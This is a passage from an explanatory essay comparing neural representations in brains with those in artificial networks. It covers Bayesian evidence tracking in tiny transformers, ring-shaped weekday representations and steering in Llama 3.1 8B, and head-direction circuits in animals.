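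Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, note that earlier studies of belief geometry didn't always include such checks. They trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, seeing one effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause matches it. Two effects that agree make the odds 16 to 1, and two that disagree bring them back to even. The best predictor therefore keeps a running total of the evidence, measured by the logarithm of the odds.

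For one set of symbols, the networks had no chance to learn which cause follows both effects. They still predicted it much better than chance, which suggests they had learned a general way to combine evidence and not just a list of cases. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activity that carried the evidence about the cause. When they changed the activity, the predictions shifted as Bayes' rule requires. The running total of evidence is therefore more than a correlate, although these networks had only 4,051 adjustable numbers and a very simple world to predict.

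In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on a large language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its internal activity over questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order. The model's probabilities for the seven answers also formed a loop, because it gave most of the probability not assigned to the correct day to neighbouring days. Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99.

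The team then moved the activity from one day to another in 50 small steps. When they followed the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in between, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they cut straight across the loop, the answer jumped between days that aren't next to each other. For some tasks, the straight path also sometimes made the model give more probability to unrelated words than to any of the possible answers.

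Nobody has done a comparable experiment on the mouse's ring. This one shows that the curved shape matters for what the model does, but it shows less about how the model works out the answer. The team recorded activity at layer 28 of 32, by which point the model may have finished the calculation, so the loop could be mainly a way of storing the answer.

### From a brain to a network

Shai hoped that researchers would work out how neural activity corresponds to cognition in a brain, and then apply the same mapping to an artificial network. So far, much of what has been carried over from neuroscience is advice about method. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend Marr's levels to people who study artificial networks. They complain, as Hommel did about neuroscience, that in many studies researchers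 find a component that affects behaviour but don't explain what it does. For example, researchers located layers that carry factual information in a GPT model, but this didn't tell them where to intervene to change a fact.

Specific findings have often gone the other way, from artificial networks to neuroscience. Mante and colleagues found the selection vector in an artificial network and proposed it as an explanation for how their monkeys did the task. Wadia and colleagues used an artificial network's features to describe what neurons respond to when people see or imagine an object.

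The sense of direction is probably the best example of a description of animal brains helping to explain an artificial network. In 2020, Christopher Cueva and colleagues trained recurrent networks to keep track of a heading from the speed of each turn. After training, some units behaved like the fly's compass neurons and others like the cells that shift the bump, and the connections between them resembled the fly's. But the researchers had trained the networks on the same task, and they knew the correct heading at every moment. Applying the description to a network whose task they didn't know would be a much harder test.

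The shape of the activity isn't enough for this. The loop of weekdays in Llama is a ring, like the one in the mouse's thalamus, but that isn't evidence that Llama represents head direction. The ring in an animal counts as a compass because turning moves the activity around it and, at least in flies, because other cells use its position to steer. A map that worked in both systems would have to include relations like these.

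The running total in Mohammadpour and Franke's networks may be a more promising case. It is the same quantity that the accumulation model assigns to LIP, although these networks have no bound and no eye movement to make. Researchers could therefore run the same test on both systems: increase the total slightly after the first piece of evidence and check whether the change persists and combines with the second piece.
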